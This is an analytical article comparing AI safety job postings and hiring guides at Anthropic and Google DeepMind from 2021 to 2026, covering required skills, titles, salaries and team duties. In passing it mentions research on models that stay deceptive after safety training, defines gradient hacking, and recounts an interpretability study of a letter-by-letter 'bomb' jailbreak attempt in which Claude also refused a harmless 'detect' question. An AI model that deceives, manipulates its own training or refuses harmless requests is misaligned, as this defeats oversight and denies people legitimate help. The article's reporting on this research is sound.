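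Anthropic put the machine learning into a separate job, *Machine Learning Engineer, Safeguards*, and the fraud analyst from the bank would no longer have qualified for either job. For the new one, Anthropic still wanted SQL and data analysis tools, but it added LLMs and at least four years in machine learning engineering, research engineering or applied research. Applicants also had to be proficient at building safety systems such as classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories such as harmful and harmless) or tools that detect unusual behaviour.

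### One list for Alignment Science

Anthropic's Alignment Science team runs experiments on how powerful AI systems might go wrong and how to prevent it. In April 2024, Anthropic advertised for a research engineer on the team and sorted the qualifications into the groups below. The wording is slightly shortened.

| Required | Preferred | Waived |
|---|---|---|
| Significant software, ML or research engineering experience | Has written research papers in ML, language processing or AI safety | 100% of the skills needed for the job |
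| Some experience contributing to empirical AI research projects | Experience with LLMs | Formal certifications or education credentials |
| Some familiarity with technical AI safety research | Experience with reinforcement learning | |
| Prefers fast-moving collaborative projects to extensive solo efforts | Experience with Kubernetes clusters and complex shared codebases | |
| Picks up slack, even outside the job description | | |
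| Cares about the impacts of AI | | |

Only three of the six requirements are technical. Anthropic wanted "significant" engineering experience, but only "some" experience of AI research and "some" familiarity with safety. Ordinary software engineering counted as engineering experience, which Jones would have supported.

However, Jones hadn't asked for research experience. An engineer who could fix PyTorch but had never worked on an AI research project would have been welcome in 2021 but would have missed one of the requirements in 2024. This isn't good evidence that Anthropic had become stricter, because Jones was recruiting for the whole company and the 2024 posting was for one research team. The waiver also let people apply without some of the skills.

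Anthropic preferred experience with LLMs but didn't require it, which is odd because the sample projects were mostly experiments on them. This was odder by mid-2026, when several of OpenAI's alignment teams put hands-on experience with large models at the top of their lists and Anthropic still treated it as a bonus. Perhaps Anthropic was willing to teach people, or perhaps nobody had updated the line. The distinction may also have stopped mattering, because by 2026 almost anyone with experience of empirical AI research had probably worked with LLMs.

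Python isn't in any of the three lists, but by January 2026 Anthropic had added a note above them saying that it conducted all interviews for the role in Python, so applicants needed to know it. The note wasn't in a March 2025 copy of the posting, which makes this one of the few changes to the skills Anthropic asked for.

### New topics, titles and salaries

The table shows what changed across five copies of the Alignment Science posting. The qualifications in the previous table are the same in all five.

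| Copy | Title | Research topics | Salary range |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Research Engineer, Alignment Science | No list, only seven papers | $280,000–$600,000 |
| March 2025 | Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science | Four | $280,000–$690,000 |
| January 2026 | Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science | Seven | $315,000–$340,000 |
| March 2026 | Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science | Seven | $350,000–$500,000 |
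| June 2026 | Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment | Seven | $350,000–$500,000 |

In April 2024 applicants had to work out the team's interests from its papers, including one on models that stayed deceptive after safety training and another on whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. By March 2025 Anthropic had named four topics: AI control, stress-testing, scalable oversight (keeping models helpful and honest even when they become more capable than people), and automated alignment research (building AI systems that speed up the team's own work).

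By January 2026 Anthropic had added pre-release assessments, safeguards research and model welfare, which is the study of whether AI models have moral status and, if so, how people should treat them.

The list of topics grew partly because of new work. In 2025 Anthropic set up a Safeguards Research Team of ten people to study jailbreaks, automated searches for a model's weaknesses, and ways of monitoring models. But Anthropic also gave names to work the team already did. The sample projects in the April 2024 posting included building tools for testing jailbreaks and running experiments that fed into Anthropic's safety policy. Model welfare looks like the only entirely new topic, as nothing in the 2024 posting resembles it.

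Anthropic added no qualification for model welfare, though such work might need different skills from, say, research on jailbreaks, because moral status is partly a philosophical question. It also kept the same six sample projects from April 2024 to June 2026, none of which concerns welfare. Most likely, Anthropic treated the list of qualifications as a general description of a good colleague on the team and didn't revisit it when the research changed.

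The change of title probably made little difference to the job. In April 2024, under the title "Research Engineer", Anthropic was already looking for people who could describe themselves as "both a scientist and an engineer". Its standard text for postings also said "We do not have boundaries between engineering and research". That sentence had gone by December 2024, possibly because the company was starting to separate the two, but in July 2025 its *Join the team* page still had the heading "Engineers here do lots of research, and researchers do lots of engineering". My best guess is that Anthropic changed the title for the reason Jones gave for the job titles of 2021, which is that people apply for jobs that match what they call themselves.

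In the June 2026 posting, Anthropic dropped "Science" from the title but still called the job "Research Engineer on Alignment Science" in the text below. It also reworded the education line and added that the years of experience required would depend on the level of the job.

Pay changed much more than anything else. The pay range was $410,000 wide in March 2025 and only $25,000 wide ten months later. The written requirements were identical, so they can't explain the difference. In January 2026 Anthropic advertised the same narrow range for a job on another alignment team, so the range was probably a standard band. The earlier ranges may have covered every level from fairly junior to very senior staff.

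By March 2026 Anthropic's range was $350,000 to $500,000. The bottom was a quarter higher than in April 2024, and $100,000 higher than the bottom of OpenAI's range for alignment researchers in May 2026. These figures exclude equity, which Anthropic described in 2024 as a major part of total pay.

### Fine-tuning and safeguards

The other alignment team was recruiting through Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Scientist/Engineer, Alignment Finetuning* (copy from January 2026). The team trains models to be more honest, reason better about morality and have good character, largely by generating artificial training examples. It had filled its 2025 places but was still collecting applications for later.

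All eight of its requirements were about technical ability or education. Anthropic wanted strong programming skills, especially in Python, and experience of training models and running experiments on them. It also wanted a record of implementing machine learning research, familiarity with ways of measuring a model's performance, and a master's degree, PhD or equivalent experience. Anthropic preferred but did not require experience of fine-tuning language models, although fine-tuning was the team's whole purpose. It also preferred a background in alignment research, whereas Alignment Science required some familiarity with safety research.

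The alignment teams' stated requirements differed widely, as two hypothetical applicants illustrate. The first has spent three years in a university laboratory training models to recognise tumours in scans, and has never read a paper on AI safety. She could meet the requirements for Alignment Finetuning but not those for Alignment Science. The second built payment systems for eight years, then spent three months helping with a study of how models respond to jailbreaks. He has a good case for Alignment Science but little evidence that he can train a model.

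Anthropic's requirements for safeguards researchers were less settled. *Research Engineer / Scientist, Safeguards* (2024), which a job board dated 20 December, required at least four years in research engineering or applied research, preferably in trust and safety. It also required significant experience of Python and machine learning, and proficiency in building "trustworthy and safe AI technology". Anthropic preferred applicants who had fine-tuned LLMs, written papers and developed evaluations.

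By August 2025 Anthropic was recruiting for a Robustness Team, which worked on jailbreaks and monitoring and belonged to both Alignment Science and the safeguards organisation. Anthropic copied the team's required and preferred qualifications word for word from the Alignment Science posting, so it no longer asked for a fixed number of years of experience or a background in trust and safety.

Whoever wrote the posting probably reused the list to save time, rather than because Anthropic thought it had worked well. The company also copied the six sample projects, including one that had little to do with jailbreaks. It was on AI debate, in which models argue against each other to help a judge find the truth. The application form gives a better idea of what "some familiarity" with safety research meant in practice. Applicants had to propose three projects that fitted the team's priorities and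 link to their most relevant piece of work.

Anthropic's *Machine Learning Systems Engineer* (2025), another posting for safeguards research, was more specific about model training. Applicants had to understand basic ideas such as overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones, and be able to write custom training loops. A training loop is the code that repeatedly shows a model some examples, measures its error and adjusts its parameters. Libraries supply standard versions, but a researcher who wants to change what happens at each step, such as by inserting an attack on the model, has to write her own. A student can learn to do this on a single GPU.

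The safeguards job for machine learning engineers became broader during 2026. Anthropic first posted *ML/Research Engineer, Safeguards* (2025) in October 2025 and last updated the surviving text in August 2026. By then, it still wanted four years of experience, but counted time in academia as well as industry. It no longer asked for SQL, and experience with classifiers, detecting unusual behaviour, attacking models to find their weaknesses, or interpretability had become a bonus. Applicants instead had to be comfortable taking work from early experiments to systems that customers use. These changes fit a job whose duties had grown to include research on automated attacks and on the safety of AI agents.

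### Where distributed training was required

Anthropic's safety postings rarely mention distributed training by name, but they do mention related things, such as large-scale machine learning systems or Kubernetes clusters. The table shows how Anthropic treated this kind of experience in its lists of qualifications, and it includes two jobs outside the safety teams.

| Job | Date of text | On a safety team? | Distributed or large-scale systems |
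|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineer, Trust & Safety | About autumn 2023 | Yes | Absent |
| Alignment Science | April 2024 to June 2026 | Yes | Bonus (Kubernetes clusters) |
| Research engineer or scientist, Safeguards | December 2024 | Yes | Absent |
| Alignment Finetuning | January 2026 | Yes | Absent |
| Software engineer, Safeguards | January 2026 | Yes | Absent |
| Machine learning engineer, Safeguards | January and August 2026 | Yes | Bonus (large-scale ML systems) |
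| Systems engineer, reinforcement learning | January 2026 | No | Bonus (distributed systems, LLM training) |
| Production post-training | January 2026 | No | Required |

Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Production Model Post-Training* advertised a job in London on the team that turns the company's base models into the versions of Claude that customers use. The company welcomed people at various levels of experience, but said that proficiency in Python, deep learning frameworks and distributed computing "is required for this role". Applicants also needed experience of training, fine-tuning or evaluating LLMs. A keen interest in AI safety was only a bonus. Anthropic (2026) was still advertising production post-training work in July.

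Anthropic's postings for alignment researchers did not require knowledge of distributed computing. This posting did, but it was for production post-training, which can be mistaken for safety work because it uses some of the same methods as the alignment teams, including RLHF.

The difference probably comes from how the teams divide the work. Alignment Finetuning invents new training methods, shows that they improve a model's behaviour, and works with other teams to add them to production models. The production team makes new methods run reliably at full scale. Its engineers may have to handle incidents at short notice, even at weekends, so they have little time to learn distributed systems on the job. A researcher testing a new method can often use a smaller model, or software that colleagues maintain.

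In 2021, Jones described an older kind of research organisation, where researchers built prototypes and tossed them "over the wall" for engineers to clean up. He argued that this no longer worked because the prototypes now needed serious engineering. In its 2026 postings, Anthropic still expects both teams to do research and write good code, but it has specialists for the heaviest systems work, which is a little closer to the older arrangement than Jones suggested.

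The lists may also understate how much large-scale work safety staff do. In April 2024, for example, Anthropic expected its interpretability engineers to run experiments "at scale in large models". Engineers doing that work will eventually run into the problems of distributed systems, even if they didn't need to know about them to apply.

Not every job in model training required such experience, either. In January 2026 Anthropic sought a systems engineer to improve the software it used for reinforcement learning. One sample project was to build a system that regularly launched test training jobs, so that the team would notice problems quickly. Anthropic asked for at least four years of software engineering experience and a wish to learn more about machine learning research. Experience with large distributed systems, LLM training and even Python was a bonus. On paper, a strong software engineer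 could apply without the few months of machine learning study that Jones had told a newcomer to expect in 2021.

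## What did Google DeepMind ask for, from 2022 to 2026?

Google DeepMind's official safety postings often asked for less than the hiring guides its researchers wrote. In July 2026, for example, the official minimum for its main safety team included three years' experience in software or machine learning and some work with research teams. That month the team's leaders didn't mention a number of years, but wrote that they wanted people who shared their worries about AI, acted on their own initiative and could get a lot done with coding agents.

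### Before the 2022 guide

No DeepMind posting for a technical safety job seems to survive from 2021. The closest is a general advertisement for research scientists that closed that October, in which DeepMind named safety as one of nine fields its scientists drew on. The duties involved building models of perception. In September 2021, Gu, in *[Jobs] DeepMind Applied (MTV, LON) is hiring Research Engineers*, asked research engineers for strong Python or C++ and proven knowledge of machine learning or statistics, but those weren't safety jobs either.

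An older clue comes from *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*. Leike, who worked on DeepMind's technical safety team before he led alignment at OpenAI, said the DeepMind team most lacked people with a machine learning doctorate, or comparable experience, who would move into safety work. He took much the same view at OpenAI in 2023.

### Two teams with different needs

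In DeepMind's May 2022 hiring guide, *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams*, Shah and Irving (2022) described two safety teams. Very roughly, the Alignment Team came up with approaches to alignment, and the Scalable Alignment Team made those approaches work on the strongest models available.

The Alignment Team ran many small projects. Its researchers used abstract arguments to judge whether a method might work on more powerful systems, which was faster than testing it on a huge model but taught them less about reality. Some projects involved no experiments, such as estimating how likely various alignment plans were to succeed. Others used experiments to study how networks learn. Researchers had a lot of freedom to choose projects, but they first had to convince their manager that a project was a good way to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction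 or a similarly permanent disaster) and find enough colleagues to work on it.

The Scalable Alignment Team had fewer projects and worked mainly with large language models. It planned to have models criticise their own answers and explain their reasoning, so that people could supervise a model even when they couldn't easily spot its mistakes themselves.

Because of these differences, the teams needed different engineering skills. Scalable Alignment valued experience with high-performance computing or large shared codebases in its research engineers. It also hired software engineers, who needed experience with both but didn't need any in machine learning. On the Alignment Team, many of a research engineer's projects would use smaller models that were "less of an engineering challenge", though a few used DeepMind's largest models.

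The Alignment Team was also willing to accept somewhat weaker technical skills from applicants with good conceptual reasoning. When a reader asked whether its research scientists needed practical machine learning, Shah said they did and would have a coding interview. But he could imagine hiring someone who did only passably on machine learning and rather badly on coding, if their past work and other interviews showed excellent conceptual reasoning. He wouldn't go further, because he didn't trust abstract reasoning about AI from people who knew very little about how it works in practice. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have made this allowance in its alignment postings.

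Google DeepMind's official posting for these scientists, *Research Scientist, Alignment*, was even less strict about technical skills. It required only a PhD in a technical field or equivalent practical experience. Knowledge of alignment was a bonus, and the listed qualifications didn't include programming. The posting is undated, but it is probably from around 2022 because it defines the team's work in nearly the same words as the 2022 guide.

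### Reproducing a paper in a few hundred hours

As a rough test for research engineers, Shah and Irving said DeepMind would probably want to interview applicants who could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours and whose interests matched the team's. At 40 hours a week, 300 hours is seven and a half weeks.

Suppose an applicant chooses a paper on grokking, one of the subjects the Alignment Team was studying. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples, then learns a rule that works on new examples only after a long period of training that seems to achieve nothing. The applicant could observe this by teaching a small network addition that wraps around at 97, as hours on a clock wrap around at 12, so that 60 + 50 gives 13. They would train the network on half of the 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible sums and test it on the rest.

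The network soon gets almost every training sum right but only about 1% of the others, which is what it would get by guessing. If she stops here, she will conclude that the paper was wrong. But she may need to train the network a hundred times longer, or she may have a bug. She may also have left out weight decay, a setting mentioned only in the paper's appendix that keeps shrinking the network's parameters. She will spend most of her 300 hours telling these explanations apart.

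DeepMind's test is quite different from the pull-request test that Andy Jones of Anthropic had proposed six months earlier. Jones wanted people who could improve a large, shared piece of software such as PyTorch, even if they knew little about how models learn. DeepMind's test requires applicants to understand a research paper and work out why a model is learning badly, but their code can be short and messy. Someone might therefore pass either test and fail the other.

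DeepMind's test was also easier to try at home, because anyone can pick a paper and count the hours. Its weakness is that "typical" could describe papers that need very different amounts of computing power. The grokking experiment runs on one GPU, but an applicant who chose a paper on training a large language model couldn't have afforded the computing power.

### A job for cognitive scientists

The Scalable Alignment Team also wanted research scientists from cognitive science. These applicants didn't need machine learning experience, but they needed a record of research in their own field and an interest in working with people who knew machine learning. Their job was to design and run experiments with human participants, either as standalone studies or as part of experiments with models.

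The team needed them because its plan relied on human judgement. One of its ideas was to have AI models debate each other, with a person as the judge. This is useful only if people tend to pick the model that is right.

Researchers can test this without any AI. For example, one physicist could defend the correct answer to a problem and another a wrong one, while a judge who knows no physics decides between them. If 52 of 100 judges pick the right answer, they have done barely better than guessing, but if 85 do, training models to debate may be worthwhile. A cognitive scientist would know, for instance, how to check that the judges weren't just siding with the more confident speaker.

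The surviving safety postings from 2025 and 2026 don't include this job, although debate was still part of the team's plans. In early 2025 the team hoped to show that debate could beat strong alternatives on a realistic task, but it was willing to use an artificially weak source of feedback. If a weaker model can replace the human judge, researchers need fewer experiments with people, which may be why the role disappeared.

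### How much safety reading?

Shah and Irving wanted applicants to understand the basic reasons for working on alignment and to be able to reason about AI systems that didn't exist yet. They didn't expect applicants to have read hundreds of papers and blog posts on alignment, or to have their own plan for solving it.

One of DeepMind's sample questions was whether an AI assistant would "gradient hack" if it learned about its own training process. A model gradient hacks when it behaves in a particular way during training to influence how the training changes it. The question has no correct answer, and applicants could ask what the term meant. DeepMind wanted to see how they approached a confusing, badly specified problem, since alignment research involves many of these.

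As written, this is less demanding than Anthropic's 2024 request for some familiarity with technical safety research, and much less demanding than OpenAI's August 2024 request for a "deep understanding" of alignment techniques. It is closer to Jones's request for thoughtful views on AI and the future.

However, applicants did have to care about the subject. Shah told a reader that DeepMind had so many applications that, before the interviews, it needed to filter out people who weren't interested in alignment. It had added a question about applicants' reasons for applying, because many cover letters didn't mention any. The Scalable Alignment Team was flexible about those reasons. It welcomed people mainly concerned about other harms from language models, as long as they were excited about removing even harms that people would struggle to notice.

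### Lower bars in the official postings

A year later, Google DeepMind asked for much less than the paper-reproduction test in *Research Engineer, Safety*, a job advert that closed on 9 June 2023. Applicants needed a technical degree or equivalent experience, and had to code in at least one language, preferably Python or C++. They also had to communicate well and know enough mathematics, statistics and machine learning to understand research papers. Experience of machine learning and "a real passion for AGI safety" were only "nice to have".

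Someone who could program in C++ and follow a paper would have met every requirement in the posting, even if they had never trained a model and had no interest in safety. Shah and Irving would almost certainly have rejected that person. The posting probably listed the minimum the company would consider, while the guide described someone the team might hire. It is less likely that the safety teams had lowered their standards within a year.

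Google DeepMind asked for a little more in another engineering job, *Senior Research Engineer, Alignment*, which is harder to date. A job board still carried the ad in April 2024, but the text is probably from 2022 or early 2023. It uses the name "DeepMind", which was the company's name until 2023. It also lists only London as a location, while the hiring round that Shah (2024) announced in February 2024 included jobs in San Francisco and Mountain View as well.

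Applicants for this job needed practical experience of writing and running machine learning experiments, and a strong motivation to reduce the risks of AI. Although the job was called "senior", DeepMind didn't ask for a specific number of years' experience or for experience of managing people. Having mentored or managed other engineers, or being interested in doing so, was a bonus.

### Bigger models in 2025

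By February 2025 the two teams had become the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, led by Shah. He used to think the team should study whatever seemed most important, and he still believed it had produced the best explanation of grokking. But in a hiring guide that month he wrote that its research should usually be something Google DeepMind would want to adopt, or something that needed a big laboratory's computing power, models or confidential knowledge.

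Shah admitted that research on models small enough to fit on a single GPU would go faster outside the company. At Google, even easy things were "medium hard" because the software was built for huge jobs. Engineers who wanted to work mostly on small models, as many projects on the old Alignment Team had allowed, would have had less reason to join.

The 2025 guide repeated the 2022 paragraphs about safety reading and gradient hacking almost word for word but left out the paper-reproduction test. Shah probably removed the test on purpose, since he kept the paragraphs around it, but he didn't explain why. It may have become less useful as the team moved to larger models, or as language models got better at writing the code for a reproduction.

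He also encouraged strong software engineers with "some ML background" to apply, and planned to hire more engineers than scientists at first. One reader worried that this meant safety research had become an afterthought. Shah replied that the team was only correcting a minor imbalance and would probably go back to hiring a mix by the middle of the year.

For scientists, the official requirements had become more specific. In *Research Scientist, Gemini Safety / AGI Safety & Alignment*, Google DeepMind asked for extensive research experience with deep learning or foundation models (large models that people can adapt to many tasks). Applicants had to be good at designing experiments and implementing them in Python "with real AI systems". They also needed to have thought about how to reduce AI risks, and to plan research that would affect Google's products within a few years at most.

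A physicist with a PhD, an interest in alignment and no deep learning experience would have met the requirement in the older *Research Scientist, Alignment* posting, but not this one. Applicants for AGI safety research also had to be experts in the area they applied to, such as interpretability or monitoring. This is somewhat inconsistent with the guide's relaxed advice about safety reading, though people can become experts on what happens inside language models, for example, without reading much about AGI.

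The team's new applied interpretability group was looking for someone even more practical. It wanted to use what researchers had learned about models' internals to make Google's products safer. One planned project was to build probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect when someone was using the model to help with hacking. The ideal applicant had worked in machine learning engineering and had done some interpretability research on language models.

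The group warned that new staff would spend about half their time implementing existing methods and would have much less autonomy than in a typical PhD. People elsewhere on the team could still mostly choose their own projects.

### Google's format in 2026

In early 2026 Google DeepMind was still using its older style of posting. Its *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Risk Assessment* advertised two jobs measuring whether new models could cause catastrophes. The company reused most of the qualifications it had listed for research scientists in 2025, including extensive research experience, and explained that everyone on the team was really a member of technical staff. It cared more about a general ability to assess future risks than about specialist knowledge of a subject such as biological weapons.

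By April, Google DeepMind had begun to advertise safety jobs in Google's standard format, which lists minimum and preferred qualifications. An older, undated posting for a policy team, *DeepMind is hiring Long-term Strategy & Governance researchers*, had already used those headings. The safety postings now measured experience mainly in years.

Google DeepMind's June posting, *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations, DeepMind* (2026), was for a team that builds defences against people who misuse the company's models. The table compares it with four other postings for engineers.

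| Posting | Required technical experience | Large-scale computing or large-model training | Interest in or knowledge of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, June 2023 | Can write code and understand research papers | Bonus | Bonus |
| Senior, Alignment, probably 2022 or early 2023 | Has written and run machine learning experiments | Bonus | Motivation required, knowledge a bonus |
| Risk Assessment, early 2026 | Extensive research with deep learning or foundation models | Bonus | Must have thought about reducing the risks, experience a bonus |
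| Frontier Safety Mitigations, June 2026 | Five years of software development, including three of testing, maintaining or launching products | Bonus | Knowledge a bonus |
| AGI Safety and Alignment, July and August 2026 | Three years in software or machine learning, and work with research teams | Bonus | Experience a bonus |

Google DeepMind never required experience with large-scale computing or training large models in these postings, even though its safety researchers were using bigger models by 2025. Anthropic also treated such experience as a bonus or left it out in its safety postings. Google DeepMind's engineers could presumably learn on the job, and Shah's team had its own small group to help researchers with Google's software.

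The number of years varied a lot between teams. In 2026 Google DeepMind also advertised for a *Research Engineer, Responsibility Engineering*, and wanted eight years of experience in machine learning engineering or large-scale software. The format was standard, but the company evidently chose the number for each job, probably based on how senior the role was or how much of it involved keeping software running for Google's users.

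The minimum qualifications for the AGI Safety and Alignment job were probably not closely tied to the team's research. The American posting of 22 July opened with general text about Google's engineers, who might work on search or improve compilers for mobile platforms. By 14 August, Google DeepMind had replaced this text with a description of the team's work on alignment and control, but had left the qualifications unchanged. The London posting of 23 July listed the same qualifications.

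The pay was low compared with Anthropic's and OpenAI's. The American range was $174,000 to $253,000, plus equity and a target bonus of 15%. The bottom of that range was half the bottom of Anthropic's range for alignment researchers in June 2026, and the top was barely above the bottom of OpenAI's range in May. The pay was still better than in the 2025 scientist posting, which started at $136,000.

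### What the team said it wanted

Farquhar and Shah (2026), by contrast, wrote in the safety team's own guide, *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, that they weren't looking for one type of person. They wanted to hire excellent people and adapt the team around them, but had less room to do so than before because the team had taken on more ongoing responsibilities.

Farquhar and Shah especially wanted "mission alignment", by which they meant accepting that AGI might come soon, that it could threaten humanity's existence and that they had a responsibility to do something about it. Colleagues could still disagree about the details and the best plan. They also wanted self-starters who could make good decisions under uncertainty, and people who put the team's needs first.

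This is stricter than the 2022 guide about applicants' views on AGI, but no stricter about reading. The Scalable Alignment Team had been open to people mainly worried about other harms from language models, whereas an applicant who thought AGI was far off would have struggled in 2026. People with no relevant job experience could still apply, but they needed to explain why they wanted to move into the field.

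Researchers also needed stronger engineering skills than before. Farquhar and Shah wrote that some jobs didn't need an experienced researcher, but that every researcher had to be "a fairly skilled engineer". In 2022 Shah could imagine hiring a brilliant conceptual thinker with weak coding skills, but the newer requirement leaves less room for such a candidate. Conceptual arguments about future AI still guided much of the team's work, but it expected to spend more time putting research into practice. In December 2025 Shah already expected more demand for software engineering relative to machine learning research, according to Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview with him, though conceptual ability and good research judgement still mattered.

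The standard for engineering skill had also changed. Farquhar and Shah mostly cared how productive applicants would be with strong coding agents, and allowed agents in all their engineering interviews. This may have helped people who reason well but code slowly, since an agent can write much of the code.

Google DeepMind didn't mention coding agents in the official posting for the team. In June, it listed experience of using them "with strong architectural judgment" as a preferred qualification in its posting for Frontier Safety Mitigations, on a different team. An agent can quickly write a filter for dangerous requests, for instance, but an engineer still has to decide where the filter belongs in the system and what should happen when it fails.

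### Did the real bar change?

The switch to Google's format is poor evidence that safety jobs became easier or harder to get. The stated minimum was lower in the AGI Safety and Alignment posting than in the earlier Risk Assessment one, because three years of ordinary software development could replace extensive research experience. But these were different jobs, and the second posting covered people with a wide range of backgrounds, so its minimum couldn't include much that was specific to either research scientists or software engineers.

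The team still cared about motivation after the line about it disappeared from the official list. Farquhar and Shah put it first in their own guide that month. The line probably disappeared because Google's format suits things a recruiter can check on a CV, such as a degree or years of experience, and concern about AGI isn't one of them. Farquhar and Shah asked applicants to attach a short note because, they said, mission alignment is especially hard to judge from a CV.

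The format may have mattered to people at the start of their careers. In 2022 DeepMind would probably have wanted to interview a self-taught programmer who had reproduced a difficult paper in 300 hours but had only one year of work experience. In 2026 she would have fallen two years short of the official minimum, and the words "or equivalent practical experience" applied only to the degree. Farquhar and Shah might still have wanted her, but they didn't say whether they could consider someone who missed the minimum.

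## How did research scientist roles differ from research engineer roles?

The companies asked scientists for a research record and engineers for experience building software. This difference lasted from 2022 to 2026, although the companies increasingly advertised both jobs under one title. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's interpretability team, which advertised for scientists and engineers separately. Copies of both postings survive from April 2024 and January 2026. Between those dates, Anthropic began asking engineers for more experience, kept its requirements for scientists the same, and gave both jobs the same salary range.

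### Trading research for software

In its 2022 hiring guide, DeepMind said it wanted to hire safety staff "from the Pareto frontier of all relevant skills". An applicant is on this frontier if no other applicant is at least as good in every skill and better in at least one.

Suppose DeepMind scores four applicants out of ten for research and software. Ana gets 9 for research and 4 for software, Ben 6 and 7, Chloe 2 and 9, and Dev 5 and 6. Dev is off the frontier because Ben scores higher on both. The other three are on it because no one beats them on both, so DeepMind might hire Ana as a research scientist, Ben as a research engineer and Chloe as a software engineer.

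In practice, DeepMind named seven kinds of skill, including publishing papers, conceptual safety work, tuning experiments and designing studies with human participants. The more skills are counted, the easier it is to be on the frontier. Dev, for example, would be back on it if he were better than Ben at conceptual work. The phrase therefore describes how DeepMind thought about the three jobs, but few applicants could have used it to judge whether they were good enough.

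DeepMind let research engineers, not only scientists, propose and lead projects if they were capable of it. The guide's example was a recent paper with an engineer as last author, a place that in machine learning usually goes to the person who supervised the work.

For more on the trade-off, the guide referred readers to the career advice in Shah's *FAQ* (2021), which separates people who lead alignment research from people who help with it. Leads set the direction and usually need a PhD or an extensive research record. Helpers carry out projects that leads propose, and need less research experience. The 2022 guide shows only a loose match between leads and scientists, and between helpers and engineers. People with more research experience would probably end up leading more projects whatever their titles.

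### Anthropic's two interpretability jobs

In April 2024 Anthropic's interpretability team had 17 people. It had hired ten people in 2023 and expected to keep growing. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time jobs in mechanistic interpretability worldwide, so the team's hiring standards mattered a good deal to the field.

The table compares what Anthropic asked of scientists and engineers on this team, in shortened wording.

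| | Scientist, April 2024 | Engineer, April 2024 | Scientist, January 2026 | Engineer, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties | Develop methods, design and run experiments, build infrastructure, communicate results | The same four, with infrastructure first | The same four, plus finding and analysing new components inside models | Implement and analyse experiments, make them run at scale, build tools for this team and others |
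| Required research | Strong record in any field, some interpretability work | None | Strong record in any field, some interpretability work | Some experience contributing to empirical AI research |
| Required software | Python | Significant software engineering experience, Python | Python | 5–10+ years building software, high proficiency in one language, productive in Python |
| Preferred | No list | Large-scale ML systems, GPUs or Kubernetes, language modelling, reinforcement learning, large data pipelines | No list | Codebase design, large distributed systems, work with researchers, language modelling, GPUs or PyTorch |
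| Salary range | $280,000–$600,000 | $280,000–$520,000 | $315,000–$560,000 | $315,000–$560,000 |

In 2024, Anthropic described the duties of research scientists and research engineers in the same four sentences, arranged in a different order. It told scientists that every team member "writes code, designs and runs experiments, and interprets results", and it expected engineers to help invent methods as well as build tools.

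The two roles differed much more in their requirements than in their duties. Anthropic accepted scientists from any field if they had already done some work on interpretability. There were so few jobs in the subject that many applicants must have done that work at a university or in their own time. Anthropic also wanted scientists who were comfortable with messy experiments and liked writing up their results, even when an experiment found nothing.

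The only research requirement for engineers was that they "want to learn more about interpretability research". Anthropic also asked them to have significant software engineering experience, be willing to do work outside their job description, and like pair programming, in which two people write code together at one screen.

Anthropic probably wrote the scientist posting in the summer of 2023, earlier than the date of its copy suggests. Anthropic noted that it had first posted the job in early July, and the text links to a team update from May 2023. The engineer posting mentions a paper the team published in October 2023. Some of the differences between the two postings, including the $80,000 gap between the top salaries, may therefore reflect when Anthropic wrote them.

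### Why the team wanted engineers

The October 2023 paper was also Anthropic's reason for wanting engineers "now more than ever". It was about superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. One neuron might then respond to both French verbs and baseball scores, which makes it hard to interpret. Anthropic believed that superposition had gone from an open research question to "primarily an engineering challenge".

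The team's solution was dictionary learning. It trains a second, simpler network to rewrite the model's internal activity as a mixture of many "features", of which only a few are active at a time. Roughly, training makes this sum as small as possible:

error in copying the model's activity + λ × total activity of the features

Researchers choose the number λ (lambda). A larger λ leaves fewer features active, which makes the result easier to read but the copy less faithful. In Anthropic's tests on a very small model, about 100 features were active at once when λ was 2, and the copy recovered 98% of the predictive performance that the model would lose without that activity. When λ was 10, only about 20 features were active, and the copy recovered 91%.

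Choosing between those two results takes scientific judgement. The team warned that the score it was minimising was an imperfect guide to how useful the features were, so somebody had to look at the features and decide whether they meant anything.

One of the engineer's sample projects in January 2026 was to collect petabytes of a model's internal activity and shuffle them. If one snapshot of that activity holds 10,000 numbers at two bytes each, a single petabyte stores 50 billion snapshots. They need shuffling because neighbouring snapshots come from the same document and look alike, which makes for poor training. Shuffling is hard at this scale because a petabyte won't fit in an ordinary machine's memory, so the engineer has to mix the data across many disks and cope when one fails.

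A short study in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) gives a better idea of the scientist's work. Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey studied a jailbreak attempt in which a user spelled out "bomb" letter by letter and asked how to make one. Claude refused. In earlier examples, features for bomb-making had driven the refusal, but Chen and Lindsey found none when they traced this one.

If the idea of making a bomb wasn't behind the refusal, changing "make" to "detect" shouldn't affect it. The researchers made this change, and Claude refused the harmless question too. They had meant to use the failed jailbreak only as a baseline for a successful one and hadn't expected it to make Claude more likely to refuse. Their tracing method never explained why it did, and they published that failure along with the finding.

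Chen and Lindsey needed good tools, but even with faster ones, they would still have had to think of swapping that one word. Anthropic's requirement of a research record "in any field" makes sense for this kind of work, since biologists and physicists also learn to look for tests that could prove an explanation wrong.

### Equal pay and different duties in 2026

By January 2026, Anthropic had rewritten much of the scientist posting's description of the team's research but kept all five listed requirements word for word. It had replaced most of the requirements in the engineer posting.

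The change from "significant" experience to "5-10+ years" mainly affected younger engineers. Someone with three excellent years could reasonably have called that significant in 2024, but would have fallen two years short in 2026. Anthropic asked for the same number of years in its January 2026 posting for software engineers on the Safeguards team, so this may have been the company's usual wording for experienced engineers rather than a requirement the interpretability team set itself.

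Anthropic also began asking interpretability engineers for some experience of empirical AI research. It probably borrowed that line too, since the wording exactly matches a line in its Alignment Science posting. The line about preferring "fast-moving collaborative projects to extensive solo efforts" is also identical in both postings.

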